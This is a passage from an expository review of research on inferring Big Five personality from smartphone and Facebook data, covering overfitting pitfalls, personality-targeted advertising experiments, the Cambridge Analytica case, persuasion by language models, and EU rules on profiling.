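Chittaranjan, Blom and Gatica-Perez (2011), in *Who's Who with Big-Five*, analysed eight months of logs from 83 people in French-speaking Switzerland who carried Nokia N95s. Most had never owned a smartphone before. The researchers counted each person's monthly activity, such as incoming calls, camera uses and nearby Bluetooth devices, which gave 567 user-months of data. They split participants near the median on each trait and trained a classifier to tell high scorers from low ones. It was right 75.9% of the time for extraversion and at least 69% of the time for the other four traits, compared with 52% to 62% for always guessing the larger group.

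Two choices probably raised these percentages. The researchers kept only the measures that correlated with a trait, and they seem to have calculated those correlations on all the data, including the cases they later used for testing. They also tested the classifier by leaving out one case at a time, but didn't say whether a case was a person or one month of a person's data. If it was a month, about six other months from the same person stayed in the training data, and the classifier could do well just by recognising that person's habits.

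De Montjoye, Quoidbach and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting personality using novel mobile phone-based metrics*, reported that ordinary phone logs predict personality 42% better than random on average, with accuracy reaching 61% when they sorted people into three groups. The sample was 69 people at an American university, according to *Modeling Personality vs. Modeling Personalidad* (2019). If the three groups were equal in size, random guessing would be right a third of the time, so "42% better" means about 47% accuracy. The 61% is more surprising because, with the usual normal distributions, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, roughly how well people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire agree when they take it twice.

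### How choosing features on everyone inflates accuracy

Mønsted, Mollgaard and Mathiesen (2018), in *Phone-based metric as a predictor for basic personality traits*, tried to get similar results from a much larger sample. They used two years of data from first-year students at the Technical University of Denmark, who had received smartphones for a study of social networks. Of the 730 students, they kept the 636 who seemed to use it as their main phone. Each had answered a 44-item questionnaire.

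The features described calls, texts, Facebook friends, movement and time spent near other participants. One of them is *entropy*, which measures how evenly people spread their calls over their contacts:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of calls that go to one contact, and the sum runs over all contacts. Two students who each make 20 calls to four people can have different entropies. A student who calls a partner 17 times and the other three people once each has an entropy of 0.85, while one who calls each person five times has an entropy of 2.

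Mønsted and colleagues split people into thirds on each trait and trained a classifier to predict which third each person was in. They chose the features most strongly correlated with the trait in two ways. In the safe version, they chose the features again in each round of cross-validation, using only the training group. In the other version, which follows de Montjoye and colleagues, they chose the features once, using everyone's data, before cross-validation.

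The second version makes the classifier look more accurate than it is, even though the classifier never trains on the people it is tested on, because those people's data helped to pick the features. Suppose a researcher tries 40 features that have nothing to do with neuroticism. Among 38 people, the strongest of them will correlate with neuroticism at about 0.40 on average, purely by chance. Because that correlation was found in all 38 people, including the test group, the classifier appears to predict the test group's scores, but it would fail on new people. Among 636 people, the strongest chance correlation is only about 0.10, so the same mistake does much less damage.

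Mønsted and colleagues ran both versions on their own students and on 38 people from a public MIT dataset. The table shows the improvement, in percent, over always guessing the most common third.

| Trait | 38 people, features chosen on everyone | 38 people, chosen on training group | 636 people, features chosen on everyone | 636 people, chosen on training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 35.3 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
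| Conscientiousness | 16.6 | 4.8 | −2.4 | −1.2 |
| Extraversion | 49.3 | −8.9 | 36.7 | 35.6 |
| Agreeableness | 17.6 | −5.2 | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| Neuroticism | 37.1 | 12.6 | 5.5 | −0.8 |

In the small sample, the average improvement drops from 31% to 2% when the test group is no longer used to choose the features. In the large sample, extraversion is the only trait that the classifier predicts clearly better than guessing, and it does so with both methods. Mønsted and colleagues conclude that the earlier results were probably due to overfitting.

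The safe results for the 38 people are not evidence that phones reveal nothing about personality, because each has a margin of error of 17 to 20 points. For these people, predictions of extraversion were worse than guessing, although the larger sample shows a real link.

The team had relied on the flawed version two years earlier, in *Phone-based Metric as a Predictor for Basic Personality Traits* (Mønsted, Mollgaard and Mathiesen, 2016). They analysed the same 636 students and concluded that phone use predicts extraversion and, to some degree, neuroticism. Part of the evidence for neuroticism was the 5.5% in the table, which disappeared in the safe version.

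For extraversion, a 35.6% improvement on one-in-three chance means the model placed people in the correct third about 45% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4. The study is less informative about the other traits because its features came mostly from calls and texts and didn't include which apps people used. It shows only that communication records alone predict little besides extraversion among Danish engineering students.

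### Thirty days on 624 phones

Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020) collected data on a much wider range of behaviour in *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*. They pooled three studies that LMU ran between September 2014 and January 2018, in which volunteers installed the PhoneStudy app on their own Android phones for 30 days. Of 743 volunteers, the researchers kept 624 with enough data. Those 624 people were about 24 years old on average, 60% were women, and 91% had finished the school track that leads to university. Pargent and colleagues use the same people's records in their worked example.

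The app logged 25,347,089 events, or about 1,350 per person per day. An event could be a call, a text, the start of an app, a song, a photo, a location reading, the screen switching on or a charger being unplugged. The app recorded the length of text messages but not what people said or wrote, and it replaced phone numbers with codes so the researchers could count contacts but not identify them.

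The volunteers also answered a 300-item questionnaire that measures the five traits and six facets of each. Its length makes the scores much less noisy than those from the ten- and twenty-item forms used in many studies of social media and games. Stachl and colleagues did not correct their correlations for the remaining measurement error. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.90, the correction would raise a correlation of 0.37 only to 0.39.

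The PhoneStudy researchers computed 15,692 variables from the raw events, then cut these to 1,821. Some are simple, such as the average number of outgoing calls a day. Others describe regularity, such as how much the time of first phone use varies between weekdays. The researchers could not check thousands of variables for extreme values by hand, so they mostly used averages that give extreme days less weight. They did not give the models participants' age, gender or education.

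They compared an elastic net with a random forest, since both can cope with three times as many features as people.

### Nested cross-validation

Researchers must choose settings for each model, such as how heavily the elastic net penalises large weights. If they try many settings and report the cross-validated accuracy of the best one, they repeat the mistake that Mønsted and colleagues described, but with settings instead of features. Some settings will suit the test groups by luck, and the one with the highest accuracy is likely to be among them.

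*Nested* cross-validation prevents this by running a second, smaller cross-validation inside the first:

1. Split the 624 people into ten groups of about 62 and set one group aside for testing.
2. Split the remaining 562 people into five groups of about 112.
3. For each candidate setting, fit the model on four of the five groups, predict the fifth, and rotate until every group has had a turn.
4. Pick the setting with the best average result and refit the model with it on all 562 people.
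5. Predict the scores of the 62 people set aside in step 1.
6. Repeat with each of the other nine groups as the test group.

The setting is chosen without data from the test group, so the results for that group are a fair estimate of how well the whole procedure, including that choice, would work on new people from the same population. Different rounds can end up with different settings, so the method evaluates the procedure for building a model rather than one finished model.

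Stachl and colleagues repeated the outer loop ten times with new random splits, which gave 100 test groups. If they tried a hypothetical 20 settings, each test group would require 101 fits, and the 35 traits and facets together would require more than 350,000 fits for one kind of model. In LMU's press release *The most personal device* (2020), Stachl says that the team had to use a supercomputing centre near Munich. The release also describes the test data as a new dataset, but the test groups came from the same 624 volunteers as the training data.

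### What the phones predicted

Random forests performed better than the elastic net on average, so the table shows the random forest results. Each correlation is the median over the 100 test groups.

| Trait | r | Pairs in the right order | Facets predicted, of six | Best facet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.37 | 62% | 5 | Sociableness, 0.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 60% | 5 | Love of order, 0.31 |
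| Openness | 0.29 | 59% | 5 | Openness to aesthetics, 0.29 |
| Emotional stability | not significant | – | 2 | Self-consciousness, 0.32 |
| Agreeableness | 0.05 | 52% | 0 | – |

The models beat the baseline, which guessed the training group's average for everyone, on three of the five traits and 17 of the 30 facets. The researchers corrected for all 35 tests, so few of these 20 results are likely to be due to chance. Such corrections matter more when a study tests more outcomes. *Personality Constructs Predictions Beyond FFM/Big5* (2026) extends phone-based prediction to 59 traits and types from 16 theories of personality and values. Even if none of them were predictable, about three would pass an uncorrected 5% test by chance.

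Some predictions that passed were barely better than ones that failed. Caution, a facet of conscientiousness, passed with a correlation of 0.20, while competence failed with 0.19. The correlations also varied a lot between test groups, with standard deviations of about 0.09 to 0.13, as expected with 62 people per group. For the whole sample, the 95% interval for extraversion's correlation of 0.37 is about 0.30 to 0.44.

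The median correlations in the abstract, 0.37 for broad traits and 0.40 for facets, are the results for the best-predicted trait, extraversion, and the best-predicted facet, sociableness. Each is a median over test groups for that one trait or facet. The median over all five traits is 0.29, and over the 30 facets it is about 0.22, if every facet that failed the test had a lower correlation than those that passed. The figures in the abstract are therefore too high as estimates of how well phone data generally predict personality, and the 0.40 is probably also partly due to luck, since it is the best of 30 results.

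Stachl and colleagues also describe the accuracy of their significant models as similar, on average, to the mean correlation of 0.34 in a meta-analysis of social media studies. The correlations they report for these models average about 0.28, excluding the 15 traits and facets that the models could not predict.

In 2021, PNAS published a correction to the paper's supporting information, which contains the full results for every model. The figures above are from the main article.

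News reports made the results sound stronger than they were. ZDNet (2020) wrote that phone data can predict four of the Big Five traits, a count that includes emotional stability based on only two of its facets. It also credited the research to Princeton University, perhaps because the journal editor who handled the paper works there.

### Calls, mornings and sports news

Stachl and colleagues sorted the features into six classes to find out which kinds of behaviour the predictions depended on. They refitted the models on all 64 combinations of these classes and estimated how much each class added, on average, to R², the share of variance explained.

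| Class of behaviour | Example | Added R², five traits | Added R², 30 facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and social behaviour | outgoing calls per day | 0.027 | 0.019 |
| App use | time spent in gaming apps | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Day and night activity | outgoing calls at night | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Overall phone activity | times the phone is unlocked | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Music | average cheerfulness of songs | 0.001 | 0.001 |
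| Mobility | size of the area someone moves in | −0.001 | −0.001 |

These gains look tiny partly because they are averages that include agreeableness, which no class of data could predict. The ranking is more informative. Location data, which many people would consider the most intrusive kind, added nothing, and music data added almost nothing.

The behaviours that best predicted personality differed between traits. For extraversion, the five most useful features were all counts of calls or ringing, three of them at night. Extraverts made more calls a day and opened WhatsApp more often. For conscientiousness, the timing of phone use was the most useful predictor. People who started and finished using their phones earlier, and whose nightly breaks varied less in length, scored higher, as did people who used weather apps and timers more. Those who unplugged their phones with more than 60% charge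 got higher predicted scores for love of order.

More open people took more photos and spent less time in sports news apps. The link with sports news may partly reflect other differences, such as gender. If the men in the sample read more sports news and also scored lower on openness to aesthetics, a model could predict openness fairly well by detecting gender. As with music, leaving gender out of the features does not prevent this.

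The most useful features for self-consciousness, the better predicted of the two facets of emotional stability, were also all about calls and contacts. Shy people probably call less, so the model may have picked up the part of this facet that overlaps with introversion. Its failure to predict emotional stability as a whole fits this reading, since worry and low mood leave fewer obvious traces in a call log.

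The models may have failed to predict agreeableness for a similar reason. A log shows that someone called their sister for ten minutes but not whether they were kind to her. Models trained on the words of Facebook posts did predict agreeableness, so the information may be in the content of communication, which PhoneStudy deliberately did not collect. Stachl and colleagues think that adding the content of messages, more sensors or longer records would almost certainly raise accuracy.

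Pooling three studies raises the same doubt as the interviews from five groups did. If average personality scores differed between the studies, a model could gain some accuracy by identifying which study a person had joined. It might do this from features such as WhatsApp use, which probably changed between 2014 and 2018.

### From traits to half-hours

A trait is how someone tends to be, whereas a *personality state* is how they are at a particular time. For example, a quiet person may be talkative on some evenings. If phones could track states, psychologists could follow changes in behaviour without interrupting people to ask them questions.

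Rüegger, Stieger and colleagues tested this in *How are personality states associated with smartphone data?* (*European Journal of Personality*, 2020). For six days, an app asked 316 Android users four times a day to describe themselves over the past 30 minutes by moving ten sliders, two per trait, between pairs such as "quiet" and "talkative". The researchers compared the 5,748 answers with what the phones recorded in the same half-hour, including movement, noise, location, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices.

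The researchers subtracted each person's average from that person's answers. Someone who usually puts extraversion at 55 out of 100 and now puts it at 80 gets a score of +25. This removes differences between people, so the model had to predict when a person was more outgoing than usual. The researchers used nested cross-validation and never split one person's answers between the training and test sets.

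They also compared the phone data with a model that used only the time and the day of the week. People tend to be more sociable in the evening and at weekends, when their phones also record more noise. Without this comparison, the microphone data would appear to add information that the time and day already provide.

Of the five personality states, extraversion was the only one that phone data predicted better than time of day did. The useful signal was the noise level around the phone, probably because people are more outgoing in company and in places such as bars. The model still accounted for only about 6% of the variation in extraversion.

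The app collected little data in each half-hour. To save battery, it listened for only five seconds at a time. Most half-hours contained no phone call, and fewer than half had any Bluetooth data, since many people kept Bluetooth switched off. The app also did not log which other apps people used, which was the second most useful class of data in PhoneStudy. A study with more data per half-hour might do better, though half an hour will always contain less behaviour to average than a month of logs.

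### Lifestyles from the same app

Averaging over a month can hide how much a person's days vary. Someone who is moderately active every day can have the same monthly figures as someone who alternates between days out with friends and days on the sofa with a phone. Zhu, Schoedel and colleagues tried to preserve this difference in *Digital Phenotyping of Lifestyle Profiles and Mental Well-Being in German Adults* (September 2026), using PhoneStudy data that 553 adults provided over two weeks in July 2020.

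The researchers described each day by ten measures, covering communication and social media apps, mobility, physical activity, surroundings and intensity of phone use. They used a statistical method called *latent profile analysis* to sort the 7,635 days into eight types, so that days of the same type had similar combinations of the ten measures. They used the same method to sort the people into seven types by their mix of day types.

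The seven types of person were only weakly related to well-being. They did not differ in overall well-being, positive mood or satisfaction with relationships. Of the four outcomes, they differed only in "positive functioning", which covers things like energy and clear thinking, and the p-value was 0.04. People whose phones showed them to be active and often offline scored 3.94 out of 5 on it, against 3.61 for those who were on the move and constantly on social apps. No other pair of types differed significantly.

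The study tested whether the link between lifestyle and well-being depends on the Big Five, rather than trying to predict personality. For example, a highly social routine might suit extraverts better than introverts. The study found no evidence of this kind of dependence. However, it measured personality with only 15 items and tested for 30 separate effects (six group differences for each of five traits) in 553 people, so it could easily have missed modest ones.

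### Android owners, volunteers and changing apps

All the PhoneStudy data come from Android phones because Apple does not let apps read an iPhone's call log or its full list of nearby Bluetooth devices. Rüegger and colleagues, who explain these restrictions, had to drop the 53% of their participants who used iPhones. Calls were the most useful source for predicting extraversion, the trait that phones predict best. An iPhone app would not have that data, so the 0.37 for extraversion can't be assumed to hold for iPhone owners.

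Self-selection among the volunteers can't be the main reason the model failed to predict agreeableness. Participants had to let researchers log their calls and movements for a month, which people who value their privacy highly or distrust researchers would refuse. Because willingness to trust is a facet of agreeableness, the volunteers may have been too alike on that trait for a model to tell them apart. But if the correlation in the general population were 0.30, the volunteers' agreeableness scores would have to spread only about 16% as widely as everyone else's to bring it down to 0.05.

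Being young and educated may matter more. A fixed bedtime may be a better sign of conscientiousness among students, who can mostly choose their hours, than among nurses on shifts. *Modeling Personality vs. Modeling Personalidad*, which analysed phone data from five countries, suggests that culture also affects how well such models work.

Apps are the least stable part of the data. The most useful features in PhoneStudy included time spent in Munich's public transport app, the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and Samsung's note-taking app, and how often people opened the football app *Kicker*. The three German apps would be of little use for predicting personality in Madrid, and the transport app would be of little use even in Hamburg. Companies can also redesign or withdraw their apps. Many apps had only a few users in the sample, so the weights on them rest on little evidence.

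Even the link between phone calls and sociability may have changed since the volunteers took part, between 2014 and 2018. A model trained on their data would misjudge sociable people who have since switched from calls to voice messages. Cross-validation cannot detect this because it mixes volunteers from all those years in both the training and test groups. A stricter test would be to train a model on the earliest of the three studies and see how well it predicts personality in the latest.

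The 2020 panel behind the lifestyle study would be an even harder test. The researchers recruited 850 people using quotas for age, gender, education and income, but relaxed the quotas when some were hard to fill. The 553 people they analysed were 42 years old on average, compared with 24 for the earlier volunteers. They used the same app and answered a Big Five questionnaire. If a model trained on the students still ranked these people correctly on extraversion, that would be much better evidence that it generalises than another round of cross-validation on the same 624 phones.

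## Advertising matched to personality: the field experiments and Cambridge Analytica

An advertiser can use the link between traces and traits without scoring any individual's personality. Facebook lets advertisers target people by interest. If the fans of a page are more extraverted than average, an advertiser who picks that page as an interest reaches a group that also tends to be more extraverted. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested whether such groups respond better to advertisements that suit their personality, using three campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people.

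### From Likes to audiences

The researchers used the myPersonality data again, this time to score pages instead of people. They gave each page the average trait scores of the US users who had Liked it. For the first campaign, which advertised a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40, they chose eight pages with high extraversion scores, such as "Making People Laugh", and eight with low ones, such as "Stargate". All sixteen had at least 400 fans and near-average scores on the other four traits.

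Fans of the first eight averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean on extraversion, and fans of the other eight averaged 0.20 below it. If the usual normal distributions hold, a random member of the first group would be more extraverted than a random member of the second about 70% of the time, so the two audiences overlapped heavily. Facebook's tools let Matz and colleagues target people by only one Like at a time, so they regard their results as a conservative estimate of how effective targeting with fuller profiles could be.

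Designers made five advertisements for extraverts and five for introverts, and each audience saw both kinds over seven days. The second campaign, for a crossword app in the United States, used the same design with openness. The table gives purchases from the retailer and installations of the app, with the rate per 100,000 people reached in brackets.

| Audience | Matching advertisement | Mismatching advertisement |
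|---|---|---|
| Introverted (retailer) | 121 of 762,197 (16) | 62 of 762,218 (8) |
| Extraverted (retailer) | 117 of 814,308 (14) | 90 of 791,270 (11) |
| Low openness (app) | 174 of 18,210 (956) | 37 of 8,926 (415) |
| High openness (app) | 140 of 29,277 (478) | 149 of 27,763 (537) |

For the retailer, matching advertisements led to 54% more purchases per person reached. The rate rose from 9.8 to 15.1 purchases per 100,000 people, or about one extra purchase for every 18,800 people. Even this small increase can be worth money. The campaign cost about £3,800, and matching advertisements cost about £8 per purchase, compared with £13 for mismatching ones. Matching had no effect on clicks, since 0.33% of people clicked either way.

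For the app, matching raised clicks from 1.1% to 1.5% of people reached and installations from 0.51% to 0.66%, or about one extra installation per 650 people. The abstract's "up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases" therefore combines the best results from two different campaigns.

### Matching against one good advertisement

These comparisons are between an advertisement matched to the viewer's personality and one designed for the opposite personality. An advertiser who knows nothing about viewers' personalities would more likely test a few versions and run the best one for everybody.

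The table allows a rough check of that alternative. The retailer's introverted advertisements led to about 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people across both audiences, and matching beat them by only 11%. All of that gain comes from the extraverted audience, where the difference between 117 and 90 purchases could be due to chance (p is about 0.09). For the crossword app, the low-openness advertisement did better than the high-openness one with low-openness people and at least as well with high-openness people, so showing it to everyone would have worked as well as matching.

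The third campaign did compare a tailored message with the company's standard one. It promoted a bubble-shooting game to women aged 35 and over who were connected to similar games on Facebook. Their average extraversion was 0.25 standard deviations below the mean, or about the 40th percentile, though Matz and colleagues call this audience highly introverted. The standard message began "Ready? FIRE!" and the tailored one "Phew! Hard day?".

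The tailored text drew clicks from 0.73% of the people it reached, against 0.56% for the standard text, and installations from 0.37% against 0.32%. That is one extra installation for every 2,000 people reached. Because the main experiment had only one audience, it can't show whether the tailored text did better because it suited introverts or because it was a better message in general. Matz and colleagues report further evidence in an appendix that general appeal does not explain the whole effect.

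### Who decided who saw which advertisement

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the campaigns were not randomised experiments. Facebook's delivery system selects which people in an advertiser's chosen audience see each advertisement, favouring those most likely to respond. Two advertisements aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people.

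Suppose an audience contains keen shoppers, who buy at a rate of 30 per 100,000 whatever they see, and others who buy at a rate of 5. If the system shows one advertisement to a group that is 60% keen shoppers and another to a group that is 40% keen shoppers, the first group buys at a rate of 20 and the second at a rate of 15. The first advertisement seems a third more effective, although neither has changed anybody's behaviour.

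The team replied that Facebook's optimisation algorithms were highly unlikely to explain the effects. The design partly supports this. A better advertisement would sell more to both audiences, and an audience that bought more would do so with either advertisement, so neither would create an overall gain from matching. To imitate the result for the retailer, the delivery system would have had to find better customers for the matching advertisement in both audiences. But a system that looks for likely buyers separately for each advertisement might do this.

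Chance alone also seems unlikely to explain how many people saw each advertisement. In the low-openness audience, twice as many people saw the matching advertisement as the mismatching one. The prices in the paper imply that the campaign spent about $240 on the first and $100 on the second, so budgets may explain the difference in size, but we still wouldn't know whether the two groups were alike. Finding out would require switching off or randomising the delivery system, and Braun and Schwartz (2024) argue that platforms have little incentive to let advertisers separate the effect of an advertisement's content from the algorithm's choice of users.

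The distinction may not matter to a retailer, for whom a sale is worth the same either way, but it matters for the claim that matching a message to someone's personality changes what that person does. In a separate letter, Sharp and colleagues went further and argued that the results refute psychological targeting. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues disagreed in *Reply to Sharp et al* and called the effects robust.

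### How Cambridge Analytica got its data

Three years before that paper appeared, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica began buying personality scores for American voters. It was a brand of the British SCL group, and Alexander Nix ran both. *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, dates the firm's interest to late 2013 or early 2014, when it learned of the Cambridge research on Likes. The firm approached several academics, and Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychologist, ended up collecting the data and building the models. In his *Written evidence* to the UK Parliament, Kogan said that SCL dropped Stillwell and Kosinski because they asked for $500,000 to work on models of unproven commercial value.

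In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps would lose access to data about their users' friends, but existing apps could keep that access for another year. Kogan already had an app, and he turned it into the one that became known as "thisisyourdigitallife". A survey company recruited Americans and paid them a few dollars to answer questions and connect their Facebook accounts.

Half of the people asked to share their Facebook data at first refused. The firm and Kogan then added a promise that the app would "NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". But the app collected each user's Facebook ID, which links to their profile. It also collected the names, birthdates, locations and Likes of users' friends, who had never seen the app. The FTC estimates that the app had 250,000 to 270,000 users and collected data from 50 to 65 million of their friends, including at least 30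 million identifiable US consumers. Facebook's own estimate was up to 87 million people worldwide.

Kogan's company trained a model on the app users' answers and Likes, then applied it to their friends, for whom it had only Likes. It generally required at least 10 Likes to treat a score as reliable. With 10 Likes, the model in the 2015 study judged personality more accurately than a work colleague, but not than people closer to the person. The company then matched the scores to voter records by name, birthdate and location, first for 11 states and later for the other 39. The surveys also asked about politics, so some of the scores covered party leaning and voting habits as well as personality.

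Cambridge Analytica and SCL paid more than $500,000 for this work, or about two cents for each identifiable American. Cambridge Analytica never answered the Federal Trade Commission's complaint, so the Commission took the alleged facts as true (Phillips, *Opinion of the Commission*). The Commission found by a 5–0 vote that the firm had deceived people and ordered it to delete the data, but the firm was already bankrupt.

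### What the firm claimed and what investigators found

Nix's claims went far beyond 30 million people. In November 2015 he told a journalist, "We've modeled every personality of every voter in the United States" (quoted in Miller, 2015). In its marketing material, the firm advertised over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. According to a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the firm also claimed to know how most people would vote and which of them were open to persuasion. The summary also quotes the political scientist Eitan Hersh, who called the firm's claims "basically impossible".

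The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had the best access to the evidence behind these claims. It examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data and tried to reconstruct the firm's methods. Its final letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020) lists some of the files the firm held in September 2015, two months before Nix's boast. Personality inventories covered 30 million people, about 13% of the number of adults cited in the marketing material, with ten data points each. The largest consumer file had 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people. Someone in every listed file would have had a little over 4,100 data points, and most people would have had far fewer.

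The firm may have used consumer data to predict personality scores for other voters. Those scores would have been predictions based on earlier predictions, with the errors of both steps. The ICO found that the firm used the Facebook data to predict further scores, including partisanship, and applied them to everyone in its database. It also found signs that the firm used similar models, based on predicted personality, with data from the Republican National Committee.

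Staff used ordinary methods. They downloaded free, widely used software libraries, tried several kinds of model and kept the most accurate. The models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on, but the ICO thought their accuracy for anyone else was "likely much lower", another case of overfitting. Some staff doubted the predictions and worried about how the firm's public statements compared with its actual work.

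Kogan told the US Senate that the scores were useless for targeting individuals. According to Courthouse News' *Cambridge Analytica Quiz Designer Apologizes For Data Mining Role*, he said that the model got all five traits right for 1% of users and all five wrong for about 6%. If the traits were independent and equally hard to predict, the model would have been right about 40% of the time on each. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time with three equal groups and 50% with two, but Kogan did not say how many groups he used. He also had reason at the time to make his work look harmless.

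Neither regulator measured an effect on votes. The Federal Trade Commission's case concerned the false promise about data and the firm's claims to follow a privacy agreement. The ICO suspected that the firm had used the data in the 2016 presidential campaign, but could not determine from the digital evidence which data, if any, were used in any specific part of a campaign. It found no role for the firm in the Brexit referendum beyond early enquiries. Kogan's data could not have helped there because the firm had received data only on US voters.

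Nobody has shown that the firm's personality targeting changed an election or that it had no effect. Hersh (2018) told the Senate that news media exaggerate campaigns' technical feats at every election, and that researchers would need Facebook's data to find out what targeting had done in 2016. Facebook paid £500,000 in Britain and $5 billion in the United States for mishandling data, a British court fined SCL Elections £18,000 for ignoring an enforcement notice, and Nix was banned from running companies for seven years.

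### Messages written by language models

Matz and colleagues needed professional designers for every version of an advertisement. A language model can write a version for each trait in seconds, so tailoring now costs almost nothing. It is still uncertain how much more effective tailoring makes an advertisement.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) tested advertisements that ChatGPT wrote for different personalities. In one study, people rated an iPhone advertisement as more effective when it matched their extraversion or openness. Someone one standard deviation more extraverted was willing to pay $33 more for the phone after reading the extraverted version. The figure for openness was $19, which was not statistically significant at the usual level. The paper reports no such effect for the other three traits in this study.

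These participants' personality scores came from their own questionnaire answers, whereas an advertiser would have to infer them. If the inferred score correlated 0.40 with the questionnaire score, as predictions of extraversion from Likes did in 2013, the $33 would shrink to about $13 per standard deviation of the inferred score. The participants also did not have to spend the money.

Similar experiments have tested political messages. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), 2,851 people in Britain, in four samples, each rated the persuasiveness of ten advertisements from 1 to 5. They rated advertisements that matched their level of openness as more persuasive than ones that did not. In a follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, the advantage remained even when people were warned. But finding an advertisement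 persuasive is different from changing one's mind. The first paper supports its measure with a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. That correlation leaves 83% of the variation in attitudes or intentions unexplained, so a small gain in ratings could mean a very small gain in votes.

Experiments that measured opinions directly have found less benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) used GPT-4 to write political messages for 8,587 people, tailoring some of the messages to the reader's demographic and political details. Both kinds of message changed opinions, the tailored ones by 4.8 percentage points and the general ones by 6.2, a difference that was not statistically significant.

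In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 language models. Personalising the conversation added less than one percentage point to its persuasive effect. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its answers with facts and evidence, increased persuasion much more.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), a well-known experiment, points the other way. Salvi and colleagues had people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and party, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the debates where the two differed. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as the humans. A live debate gives a model more chances to use such facts than a single message does, which may explain part of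 the difference.

The last three experiments tailored messages mainly to demographics and politics, so they don't directly test matching messages to personality. They do show that a fair test needs a strong general message for comparison, whereas the 2017 comparison used mismatched advertisements. Chatbots that store facts about their users could tailor messages using much richer profiles, but these experiments did not test that.

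### The law on inferred traits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers inferred traits as well as collected facts. It defines *profiling* as any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including their preferences, interests and behaviour. A company therefore needs a legal basis to attach an extraversion score to an identifiable person. That person can ask for a copy of the score and can object at any time to profiling for direct marketing.

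The regulation gives the strictest protection to *special categories* of data, which include health, political opinions and sexual orientation but not personality. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal such information also count. A neuroticism score might therefore qualify if a company uses it as a sign of depression, but probably not if the company uses it to sell holidays. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as rejecting a job applicant. Most advertisements don't have such effects.

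Matz and colleagues collected no information about any individual, but they point out that anyone who clicked on an advertisement shown only to fans of introverted pages revealed something about their personality to the advertiser. If the advertiser recorded the visitor as an introvert, the GDPR would apply, but the visitor would have little chance of knowing that this had happened.

EU rules are stricter for political advertising. Since October 2025, a regulation has allowed online political advertisers to target people with personal data only if those people supplied the data themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The friends in Kogan's dataset had not supplied their data themselves or agreed to this use.

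Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act classifies police systems that combine personality with other evidence as *high-risk* and permits them under conditions.

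Hiring systems are high-risk too, including those that filter applications, evaluate candidates or target job advertisements. A hiring system that profiles people can't use the Act's exemption for minor tasks, so software that scores applicants' personality from their posts or from a game would count as high-risk. Its makers must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the system is. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

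## How accuracy compares across data sources

The accuracy of personality inference varies widely across the studies so far: 0.05 for agreeableness from phone logs, 0.56 for Likes and 0.72 for conscientiousness from interviews. A *meta-analysis* averages the results of many studies, so its estimate depends less on any single one.

Four meta-analyses cover this research. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) pooled studies of several platforms. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) included only Facebook studies that built a predictive model. *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, Elhai and Montag, 2023) pooled smartphone studies, with looser inclusion criteria. *Digital data and personality* (Hinds and Joinson,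 2024) covered many kinds of digital data and included studies in which people, rather than models, judged personality.

| Meta-analysis | Data | Studies | Correlation with self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azucar and colleagues | social media | at most 16 papers | 0.29 (agreeableness) to 0.40 (extraversion) |
| Marengo and Montag | Facebook | 23 | 0.34 on average |
| Marengo, Elhai and Montag | smartphones | 21 | 0.35 for extraversion, 0.23 to 0.25 for the rest |
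| Hinds and Joinson, computers | social media, video, phones and others | 42 | 0.30 on average |
| Hinds and Joinson, human judges | ratings of 24,124 people | 30 samples | 0.38 (neuroticism) to 0.57 (openness) |

The Facebook average is 0.34 in the paper and 0.33 on the journal's abstract page. The four meta-analyses in the table reach similar results, but they are not fully independent. Davide Marengo worked on three of them, and 14 of the 21 papers behind the Facebook average came from the list that Azucar and colleagues compiled. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no newer meta-analysis of accuracy, so the pooled figures provide little or no evidence about language models. *The (in)effectiveness of psychological targeting* (Perla, Maran and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a different question, whether matched messages persuade people.

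### What lies behind the Facebook average

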